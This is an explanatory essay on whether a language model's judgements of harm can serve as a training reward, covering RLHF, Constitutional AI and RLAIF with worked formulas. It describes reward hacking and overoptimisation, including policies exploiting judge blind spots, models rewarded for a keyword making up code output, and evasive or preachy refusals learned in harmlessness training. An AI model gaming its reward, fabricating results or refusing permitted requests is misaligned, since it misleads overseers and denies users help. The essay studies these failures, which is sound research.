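# Whether a language model's own judgement of harm can be trusted as a reward signal

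## How a model's judgement of harm becomes a training reward

A language model is a program that continues text. To offer one as an assistant, a company has to train it further so that it answers questions usefully and refuses to help with harmful acts such as poisoning someone. Much of this training uses rewards. The model writes a response, the response gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores used to be based on comparisons made by people the company paid. Since late 2022, developers have increasingly used a language model to compare responses, and in some methods a model scores its own work. It is an open question whether language models judge harm well enough for this job, and the answer depends a good deal on how their judgements are converted into rewards.

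The *policy* is the language model under training. A *judge* is a language model that assesses how harmful a response is; some papers call it the feedback model, the labeller or the grader. *Self-judgement* means that the judge and the policy are the same model, copies of the same model, or models from the same family. These cases differ enough that it matters which one an experiment used.

### The human version

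The AI version copies a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, an early assistant. About 40 contractors wrote answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of text. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy so that its responses earned higher numbers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the human signal was itself noisy.

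People in this scheme supply comparisons and the policy needs scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives as follows. Give each response a hidden strength and write it as exp(r), where r is the response's score. The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

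Training then looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it has them the wrong way round. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 points, the loss rises to 2.13. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss. A score of 3 means that a rater would pick that response over one scoring 2 about 73% of the time. Both responses could still be harmful, so the score does not show that a response is safe.

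Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied RLHF to harm in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply when asking for help, and the more *harmful* one when trying to provoke bad behaviour. Many of the resulting policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who had expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers' explanation is that a reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and already scores very well on harmlessness, while data made of harmful choices teaches a policy what to avoid but never shows it a thoughtful way to respond.

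### Critique and revision

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, using no human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote *principles*, short statements of how the policy should behave, and called the collection a constitution. Their procedure has a supervised stage, in which a model rewrites its own bad answers, and a reinforcement learning stage, in which a judge compares answers.

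The supervised stage starts from a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful. The researchers give it a prompt meant to draw out a harmful response. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then append an instruction to identify ways in which its response is harmful, unethical, illegal and so on. The model writes a critique saying that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next, the researchers ask it to rewrite the response to remove the harmful content. In the new response, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and mentions the possible legal trouble. The researchers discard the critique and keep the original question with the new answer.

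Since that pair has the same format as the first one, the researchers could repeat the loop, and they ran it four times per prompt. Each round used a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, some general and others aimed at a particular concern, such as whether the answer suits young children. The model sometimes wrote a revision when it should have written a critique, so the researchers gave it a few worked examples. They judged that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones changed little. When they skipped the critique and asked for the revision directly, small models did worse, but there was no noticeable difference for large models. They kept the critique partly because it gives some view of the model's reasoning.

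This produced revisions for 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest. The researchers then took a pretrained model, which had only learned to continue text, and fine-tuned it on the revisions from every round. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. This stage gives the second stage a model that already behaves fairly well, but it doesn't use a reward yet.

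### From a two-option question to a score

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. A judge then receives the conversation, one principle and the two responses, labelled (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". This stage has its own 16 principles, and the researchers again drew one at random each time. Under a typical principle, the judge must decide which response is less harmful and choose the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

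A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the judge does not have to write an answer. The researchers read off the log-probabilities of (A) and (B) and converted them to probabilities that sum to one. The wifi prompt can illustrate the arithmetic, though the paper does not use it at this stage and the numbers here are invented. Suppose response A refuses and explains the legal risk, while response B refuses and then adds that people often leave the password printed on the router. If the judge gives (A) a log-probability of −0.5 and (B) one of −1.5, the resulting probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. This pair is the *AI preference label*. It is called a soft label because it records the strength of the judge's preference as well as which response it preferred.

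The reward model learns from soft labels through a small extension of the Bradley-Terry loss. With p as the judge's probability for A, and d as the difference r(A) − r(B), it becomes

loss = −[ p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log σ(−d) ]

For a single pair, the loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p, which happens when d equals the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities. In the wifi example that difference is exactly 1, so a reward model that fits the label well scores response A one point above response B. It reproduces both the direction and the strength of the judge's preference, even where the judge is mistaken. With a hard label, 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels and suspected that this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning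 that answers it gave with 70% confidence were right roughly 70% of the time.

They also tried a judge that reasons step by step before choosing, but it was overconfident. Once it had reasoned its way to an option, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels drifted towards extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by forcing every such label into the range from 40% to 60%. A 60% label corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4 points, however sure the judge was, so the clamp keeps the judge's choice but discards most of its confidence. Clamping worked, but the need for it suggests that the judge's confidence was not very informative.

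The reward model then trained on a mixture of 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the judge and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. From there on the procedure is ordinary RLHF. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher, minus a penalty for moving away from where the policy started:

total reward = reward model's score − λ × D

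D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, λ was 0.001 and D usually stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely reached a tenth of a point, enough to move a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. Bai and colleagues kept the same settings, so the penalty did little to restrain their policy, and the result depended nearly entirely on the quality of the reward model. Crowdworkers found the finished policy less harmful than its RLHF counterparts.

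Training a policy on a judge's labels or scores in this way is now called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. According to Lambert, it has become a default method, though judges today usually explain their reasoning before picking an answer, whereas researchers read only the next-token probabilities of the 2022 judge.

### How much of this is "self"

*Constitutional AI* describes its aim as self-improvement "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". This is accurate, but it covers only labels for harm. People supplied all the helpfulness comparisons. They also wrote the 16 principles for each stage, the worked examples that showed the model how to criticise and the judge how to choose, and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. The model that wrote the first critiques had already been trained with RLHF on human helpfulness labels.

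The word "self" fits the supervised stage of *Constitutional AI*, where one model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it, but it fits the reinforcement learning stage less well. The paper describes the judge there as an "independent model", typically a pretrained one with no training as an assistant, although the step-by-step variant used the helpful RLHF model. The policy was a different model from the same company's series, pretrained and then fine-tuned on the revisions. The judge finished labelling before reinforcement learning began, so nothing the policy learned could change the labels. The results therefore bear on self-judgement within a family of models, but not directly on a model that judges its own work as it trains.

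Other arrangements come closer to that. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested several at Google with PaLM 2 models. In their standard setup, as described above, the judge's labels train a reward model. The judge was the large PaLM 2 and the policy was the extra-small one, so the judge was much stronger than the policy. They showed the judge each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because the order alone could sway the verdict, especially with smaller judges.

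A reward model of this kind goes stale. It has learned from responses that the policy wrote at the start, and as training proceeds the policy writes responses that look less and less like them. Lee and colleagues proposed removing the reward model and letting the judge score responses directly during training. The prompt asks the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10, and the researchers take the probability of each rating and compute the average:

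s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

They then rescale s to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. This removes staleness, but the judge must now score whatever the policy produces, and training constantly pushes the policy to find responses that the judge overrates.

Developers have since combined the two designs. *Generative reward models* write a critique of a response and then a score, so they are both judges and reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained one by reinforcement learning and found that the starting model had to be one that already reasoned before answering; a standard Llama 3.3 model was unsuitable. Developers also write a *rubric*, or checklist, for each prompt. A judge marks the response on each item, and the marks serve as the reward. Lambert reports gains from rubrics in areas such as scientific reasoning and factuality.

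Whether a model rewards its own answers is a separate question from whether its verdicts pass through a reward model. When Lee and colleagues used an extra-small PaLM 2 to judge an extra-small policy on summarisation, they declined to call it strict self-improvement because the two had received different fine-tuning. They used the phrase only for an experiment where the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint (the same saved copy of the model). Even there, the judge stayed frozen while training changed the policy. That experiment was on helpful dialogue, and they tried direct scoring only on summarisation and helpfulness. Their one test on harmlessness used the larger judge and a reward model, so the same-checkpoint experiment provides no direct evidence about harm.

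### What Anthropic does now

Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, but the process has changed. *Claude's Constitution*, an older Anthropic page, described a two-stage process dating from 2022, in which the model critiques and revises its own responses, and AI feedback based on the principles then guides reinforcement learning. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning, and described a wider role for it. According to Anthropic, Claude itself uses the constitution to create synthetic data that can be used to train future versions of Claude. This data includes material that helps a model learn the constitution, conversations in which it might matter, responses in line with its values, and "rankings of possible responses".

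The rankings are the part that resembles a judge's verdicts. They are a form of self-judgement across generations, in which an existing Claude ranks responses to help train a later one. The announcement did not specify how much of the training signal they provide, or whether they are used to train a reward model, as was done in 2022. In *Scaling Laws*, a *Lawfare* interview with Anthropic's head of personality alignment, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed the constitution's use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The constitution can also influence a model without a judge. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reported that training on documents about the constitution improves behaviour on tests that look nothing like those documents.

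### Where the reward can go wrong

In the same announcement, Anthropic asked readers to keep in mind a "gap between intention and reality". When a judge uses written principles to produce a reward, that gap can arise in three places. The principles may not capture what people intend, the judge's verdicts may not follow the principles, and the policy may learn something other than what the verdicts reward.

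Written principles may not capture what people want. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and they recommend that a larger set of stakeholders redo the work. When their policies came out too harsh, they rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from preachy or accusatory responses, and behaviour seemed to improve. The earlier wording had left out something that everyone involved wanted. Using human raters does not prevent this problem. In the earlier Anthropic project, crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, as asked, and the assistant still became evasive. A better judge does not help either, because it applies the wrong principle more reliably.

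A judge may also misapply a sound principle. When Bai and colleagues read the critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model, they found many of them inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. By the third revision, the answer condemns theft, notes that it is illegal and suggests food banks. The fourth critique then objects that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though nothing suggests that a child is asking, and the fourth revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal. This does no great harm, and the model dates from 2022, but the mistake is systematic. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Random errors tend to cancel over a hundred thousand comparisons, but an error that the judge makes every time becomes part of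 the reward. Studies that compare judges with human raters or specialists address only this gap between a principle and how the judge applies it.

Even if the judge were right about every pair it saw, the policy could still learn the wrong behaviour. The reward model extrapolates when it scores responses unlike those in its training data, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards responses that it scores too highly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* split its human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but later the model that the policy had not trained against gave lower scores. This is *overoptimisation*, in which the score keeps rising but quality no longer keeps pace.

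Bai and colleagues saw this with AI labels too. Policies that they trained for too long began adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to provocative prompts. One such answer went to a user who had asked whether white people are superior to other races. A judge comparing two replies to that question might reasonably prefer the warmer one. The problem is the habit, which the judge can't detect because it compares only one pair of replies at a time.

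## What theory predicts when training rewards a judge's verdict

The reward that a judge supplies is never quite what the developer wants. Write v(x, y) for how good response y to prompt x really is, by the developer's own standard, and e(x, y) for the judge's error. Then

r(x, y) = v(x, y) + e(x, y)

A judge's score combines the quality of the response with the judge's error, and training uses only the total. It therefore reinforces a point gained from the judge's mistake as strongly as one gained from a better response.

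How much damage a judge's errors do depends on whether they are random or systematic. Among responses with the same true value, random errors are unrelated to content. For example, the judge might mark one reply in fifty wrongly, with nothing in common between those replies. Systematic errors depend on some property of the response, such as its tone or a missing warning. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) stress in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors during training, but cannot learn to do this with random ones.

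### Where training ends up

The usual objective is the one given earlier, the reward minus λ × D. Theorists mostly write β instead of λ, though some papers use β for the inverse, so formulas from different papers need care. With π₀ as the starting policy, the objective is

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π, π₀)

and the policy that maximises it has an exact form:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

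Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π\* into the objective and rearranging gives β log Z(x) − β × D(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and D is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so the best choice is π = π\*.

Training therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Since r = v + e, that factor equals exp(v/β) × exp(e/β), so the judge's error has its own multiplier. A smaller β makes both multipliers grow faster.

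### A blind spot in 2% of responses

Suppose that users ask how to take a common painkiller for a bad back. In 98% of its replies the policy gives the maximum daily dose. In the other 2% it leaves the dose out, and those replies happen to have a warmer tone. The judge misses the omission and scores them 1 point higher for the warmth. In every other respect the replies are equally good. (The numbers are invented.) After training, the share of harmful replies is

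0.02 × exp(1/β) / [0.02 × exp(1/β) + 0.98]

| β | Multiplier on harmful replies | Harmful share after training | Replies the judge scores correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 1 | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 53% | 47% |

This judge was right about 98% of the policy's original replies, so a developer who checked it on them would probably have been satisfied. Training does not change the judge, but it shifts the mix of replies towards those the judge gets wrong.

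The penalty offers less protection than one might hope. Raising the share of harmful replies from 2% to 53% takes a divergence D of only about 1.4, and raising it to 100% takes 3.9. Anthropic's 2022 settings allowed far more divergence than that, and at their β of 0.001 the formula puts practically every reply in the harmful group. Real training stops far short of the optimum, so the formula shows which way training pushes the model but doesn't predict where it will end up.

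Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version for any trait that a response either has or lacks. If p is the trait's share at the start, then

change in share = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among responses with the trait and m₀ is the average among those without it. The factor p(1 − p) means that the starting policy matters as much as the judge. Had only 0.1% of the painkiller replies omitted the dose, the share at β = 0.25 would have been 5% and not 53%. The averages m₁ and m₀ are also sensitive to extreme scores. A trait can spread even though the judge scores it lower on average, provided that a few responses with the trait score very high. Comparing average scores for good and bad responses would not catch this.

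The paper is about human raters. Those who like being agreed with produce a reward that favours agreement, and training amplifies that bias. The algebra is the same whether a person or a model makes the errors, so it doesn't in itself favour human labels. The choice between them depends on whether a model's errors are larger or more consistent than a person's.

### Random errors of the same frequency

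If the judge instead errs at random, but just as often, it adds 1 point to 2% of replies regardless of their content. Complete and incomplete replies are equally likely to get this bonus, so the weights of both groups rise by the same factor, 0.98 + 0.02 × exp(1/β), which cancels. The harmful share therefore stays at 2% for every β.

The policy still moves partly towards replies that scored well by luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate how much of the gain is real when true value (v) and error (e) are independent and normally distributed. The share of each extra point of reward that is real improvement is Var(v) / [Var(v) + Var(e)]. If the two variances are equal, only half the apparent gain is real, but more training still improves the policy.

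*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that, when rewards are either right or wrong, the direction of learning depends on a single number, J, which is the share of good responses that the checker accepts minus the share of bad responses that it accepts. Bad responses eventually disappear if J is above zero and become dominant if it is below zero. When J is above zero, noise mainly determines how long the bad responses take to disappear.

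This result assumes that the judge's errors are random, so it is easy to misapply to harm. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are harmful, 18% blatantly and 2% subtly, and a judge approves everything except the blatant ones. It accepts all the good responses and a tenth of the bad ones, so J is 0.9. If the errors were random, the policy would learn to avoid both kinds of harm at nearly full speed. But all the errors are on subtle harm, so the policy learns to avoid blatant harm and gets no signal about the subtle kind.

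Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors on a task with known answers. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimals, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer containing a particular word. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that accuracy was 85.6% with a sound checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". The models learned a way of answering along with the word. Those rewarded for "Certainly" opened politely and then did the sum properly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output.

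The checker's error rate predicted these results poorly. In another test, the checker accepted near misses, either on both sides of the right answer or on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models.

Egashira and colleagues also found that words that were rare at the start and usually came with wrong answers tended to fade, even though the checker rewarded them, while rare words that usually came with right answers spread. This qualifies the painkiller example. The formula for π\* describes training at its optimum, but a real run can reinforce only what the policy writes, which here was four answers per question. The task was arithmetic, so I would not infer much about harm from it, but I find the pattern uncomfortable.

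 A subtle harm usually sits inside a response that is otherwise good, which is the combination that spread.

Gupta and Joshi find throughout their survey that random errors mostly slow training, while errors that the policy can find and reproduce stall or wreck it. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. They point out that nobody has yet extended the theory of random errors to exploitable errors for the training algorithms now in common use.

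### What a pairwise label leaves out

A judge that only compares pairs of responses, instead of scoring each one directly, creates an extra problem because its labels show which response won but not why.

Suppose the judge compares a warm reply that omits the dose with a plain reply that states it, and prefers the warm one with probability 0.73. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is a score gap of 1 point. A reward model could fit this gap equally well by giving 1 point for warmth and 0 for the dose, 2 for warmth and 1 for the dose, or 0 for warmth and −1 for the dose. A warm reply that also states the dose would then score 1, 3 or −1, respectively. The third scoring would train the policy to omit safety information whatever the tone of the reply.

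More labels of the same sort do not help. The reward model can separate warmth from omission only if some pairs differ in one but not the other, and such pairs are scarce when the two occur together in the policy's own writing.

The tilt in the labels can be very small. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns human raters whose state when rating affects their choices, gives the example of a preference that shifts from 50% to 53%. This is a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.12 points. At β = 0.05, that gap would raise the 2% of painkiller replies to 18%. A test of whether a judge agrees with people would need many comparisons to detect a shift of three percentage points.

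Remedies exist if the developer knows which feature causes the problem. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) adjusts for a judge's systematic deviations when choosing which comparisons to collect, but finds that describing those deviations wrongly can change which comparisons are best to collect. Both approaches need someone to describe the error first, which is hard when the harm is subtle.

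### The measured curve

The standard measurement of overoptimisation comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its scores the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

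The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence D, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the curves were

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Best-of-n means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the result is worse than with no optimisation. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

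The independent random noise described above could flatten this curve but not make it turn down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to reward models scoring responses unlike those in their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but did not overoptimise more. The divergence penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward available at a given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

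*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that skip the reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of data. In their model the achievable gain grows roughly as

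√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the policy may use. They checked the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, choosing among sampled responses and not training a policy. The trend survived when random noise flipped 33.6% of the labels.

Extra data helps surprisingly little because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 3%. The logarithm also suggests a divergence budget of at most about 12 for the 182,831 harm comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, far below what Anthropic's settings allowed. The contrast with Anthropic's settings is rough, since reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

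For AI feedback, the main limitation of these curves is that they treat the gold model, itself a machine judge, as the truth. They measure how far a reward model departs from the judge that labelled its data, but not how far that judge departs from people. Gao and colleagues name this second gap as the main limitation of their work. In the painkiller example, the policy optimises the judge's score exactly, so a plot of this kind would show no problem.

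### Can a model judge better than it behaves?

Using a model's own judgement as a reward makes sense if recognising harm is easier than avoiding it. A policy commits to its answer a word at a time while also handling the user's request and much else. A judge reads the finished answer, applies a single principle and only has to pick between two options. The same model could then be better at judging answers than at writing them, and training would transfer that skill to its writing.

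Something like this happens in mathematics. In *TTRL* (2025), as described by Gupta and Joshi, Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each problem many times and rewarded the answers that matched its own majority. At the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers to a mathematics problem differ from one another, so most of them fail to match even a wrong majority and rightly get no reward. Training raised one model's score on AIME 2024, a competition test, from 12.9 to 40.2.

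A verdict on whether a response is harmful can be wrong in only one way, and a model with a blind spot will give the same wrong verdict nearly every time. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) shows that when the majority answer is wrong, majority voting rewards every sample that gave it and denies the reward to every sample that was right. The signal therefore gets worse as more samples agree on the mistake. If 60% of samples give the majority's wrong answer and 30% give the right one, both groups get the wrong reward, so 90% of the rewards are wrong.

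The advantage of judging over writing may also shrink as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2026), by Zhou and colleagues, tested judges that had no answer key. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers that one such judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. If the same holds for harm, self-judgement would work in blatant cases and fail in subtle ones. But the tests used problems with checkable answers, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to harm.

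The other argument for self-judgement is that a pretrained model has been trained on an enormous amount of human moral discussion. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) tries to draw moral values out of models without human labels. It cites evidence that pretrained models have much of their ability before fine-tuning, since they can match or beat their fine-tuned versions when given enough attempts. On this view, training on a judge's labels only has to get the policy to act on what it has already learned about cruelty, rather than teach it what cruelty is.

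### Shared blind spots

A judge is a useful second check if it fails independently of the policy. If the policy writes a harmful response 2% of the time and the judge misses a tenth of those, harmful responses get through 0.2% of the time. If the judge misses exactly the harms that the policy doesn't recognise, the full 2% gets through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines more generally whether alignment methods fail independently or share failures.

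Reward models built on the same pretrained language model tend to share its value biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher, with "Love" at the top, while Llama-based models favoured words about achievement and independence, such as "Freedom". The paper traced this difference to the pretrained models, and found that it persisted when reward models from both families were trained on identical preference data.

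The effect was of medium size, and a liking for the word "Freedom" is not a blind spot about harm. But these reward models kept a bias from pretraining even after learning from preference data. A judge that applies principles straight from its pretraining has had even less training that could remove such a bias.

Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, this matters more when the policy comes from the same family as the judge, because the growth of a bad trait depends on how often the policy shows it at the start and how much the judge overrates it. In the painkiller example, a starting share of 0.1% grew to 5%, while a starting share of 2% grew to 53%. If the two models have separate origins, the judge's worst blind spots may fall on things the policy rarely does, but a shared origin makes that less likely. Whether related models actually make the same errors has to be measured.

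### Does any new information come in?

The circularity objection is more basic. Once the developer has written the principles, the judge's labels depend only on those principles, the responses and the judge's own weights. Because nobody is consulted again, the labels can't add any information about what people want that was missing from the principles and the weights, however many labels the judge produces.

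A model's own judgement adds no information that its weights don't already contain, but the weights contain a great deal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes that when a model decides whether a principle applies, it supplies evidence from its pretraining data about what the words mean and how people use them. A principle against cruelty is only a few words long, but the judge applies it using thousands of examples of what people call cruel. It can't correct its judgement where those examples mislead it, or where the developer's users want something that its pretraining text doesn't reflect.

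An extreme case makes the danger clearer. Suppose a model rewards its own answers by how likely it finds them, so that r = log π₀. Putting this into the solution gives

π\* ∝ π₀^(1 + 1/β)

which only sharpens the policy's existing habits. If it has two possible answers to a question and gives the harmful one 2% of the time, training at β = 0.25 practically eliminates it. If it gives the harmful one 60% of the time, the share rises to 88%. Self-reward of this kind cleans up occasional slips and entrenches ordinary mistakes. A judge applying written principles is not this circular, but it moves in that direction to the extent that it approves of whatever the policy would have said anyway.

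Experiments with answer keys support this. Gupta and Joshi report that *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al., 2026) found that every reward based only on the model's own outputs sharpened the starting policy and eventually collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising.

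A modest amount of outside information helped considerably. When Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect checker for every tenth step, models that had stalled recovered, but those that had collapsed needed it for every second step. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), another paper in the survey, Wang and colleagues used correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they targeted the labels, but not when they picked the problems at random. Harm has no answer key, so people, in some cases specialists, would have to provide the labels. To target those labels, a developer would first need some idea of which harms the judge misses.

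## Experiments that train on AI harm labels and test the result with people

A judge's errors can in theory spread through a policy, and how far they spread depends on the judge, the policy and the amount of training. The direct way to find out is to train one policy on a judge's labels and another on human labels, then ask people which behaves better. Bai and colleagues did this for harm in 2022, and Lee and colleagues published a more tightly controlled version in 2024. Both times, people rated the policy trained on AI labels as less harmful, although the labels may not be the only reason.

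### Anthropic's crowdworker tests

Anthropic tested the models in *Constitutional AI*, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters, by having crowdworkers chat with two models at a time and choose between their answers to each message. The workers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 copies of the models saved at different points in training. Because each comparison involved two copies, an even spread would give each copy about 680 harmlessness comparisons.

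The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which chess federations use to rank players. If model A leads model B by Δ points, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The Elo scale is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with one reward-model point equal to about 174 Elo points. If A leads by 100 Elo points, workers choose A about 64% of the time.

The policies trained on AI harm labels were the most harmless, followed in order by the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, the model that had only been fine-tuned on its revisions, and the policy trained by RLHF only to be helpful. Letting the judge reason step by step before choosing made the final policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. At a given level of helpfulness, policies trained on AI labels were less harmful than those trained on human labels.

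A reward model trained only on human comparisons also gave each successive revision a higher harmlessness score, though its scores for pure helpfulness fell. The researchers advised some caution because such scores become less reliable as they get higher. Using more principles did not raise the harmlessness scores.

The success of the revisions is weak evidence that the model judged its own answers well, because a model can be good at rewriting a harmful answer and still be poor at explaining what was wrong with it. Many of the model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated. In the grocery-theft example from earlier, the model wrote in its second revision that stealing is illegal, then wrote in its next critique that the assistant should have pointed this out. The revisions could improve anyway because the revision request itself includes an instruction to remove harmful content. That would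 also explain why large models did about as well without a critique.

When the judge reasoned before labelling, clamping its labels to 20–80% helped slightly, but less than the 40–60% range Anthropic chose. The researchers judged this by reading responses, and did not report a separate crowdworker test of each setting.

Reading responses also revealed the harshness and stock reassurance that came with overtraining, which a crowdworker who sees a single conversation could easily miss.

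### What the raters were told

These tests put the policy trained on human labels at a disadvantage. Its harm labels came from an earlier Anthropic project that had rewarded evasive replies. By the time of the final tests, Anthropic wanted its assistant to explain its objections, so it told the new raters to choose the more thoughtful and transparent reply over the evasive one when both were similarly harmless. This instruction penalized the evasiveness that the human-label policy had learned. The AI-label policies were almost never evasive.

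A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that two policies are equally harmless, but one of them evades 30% of provocative messages and the other never does. Raters follow the instruction whenever they see an evasion and otherwise choose at random. The non-evasive policy then wins 30% of comparisons outright and half of the remaining 70%, or 65% in total. That is a lead of about 108 Elo points with no difference in harm at all. (The 30% is invented.)

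The paper contains some evidence that the instruction shifted the scores. The human-label policy's harmlessness Elo fell late in training, and the researchers suspected that growing evasiveness was the cause. They also scored the 52-billion-parameter policies from 0 to 4, using a language model trained to predict how successful a crowdworker would consider an attempt to provoke harm. They sampled 256 replies to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. On this scale, the same policy kept getting less harmful. The researchers warn that individual workers may use a 0–4 scale differently, so these scores are rough. Still, one would expect the two measures to diverge in this way if the Elo scores partly measured evasiveness.

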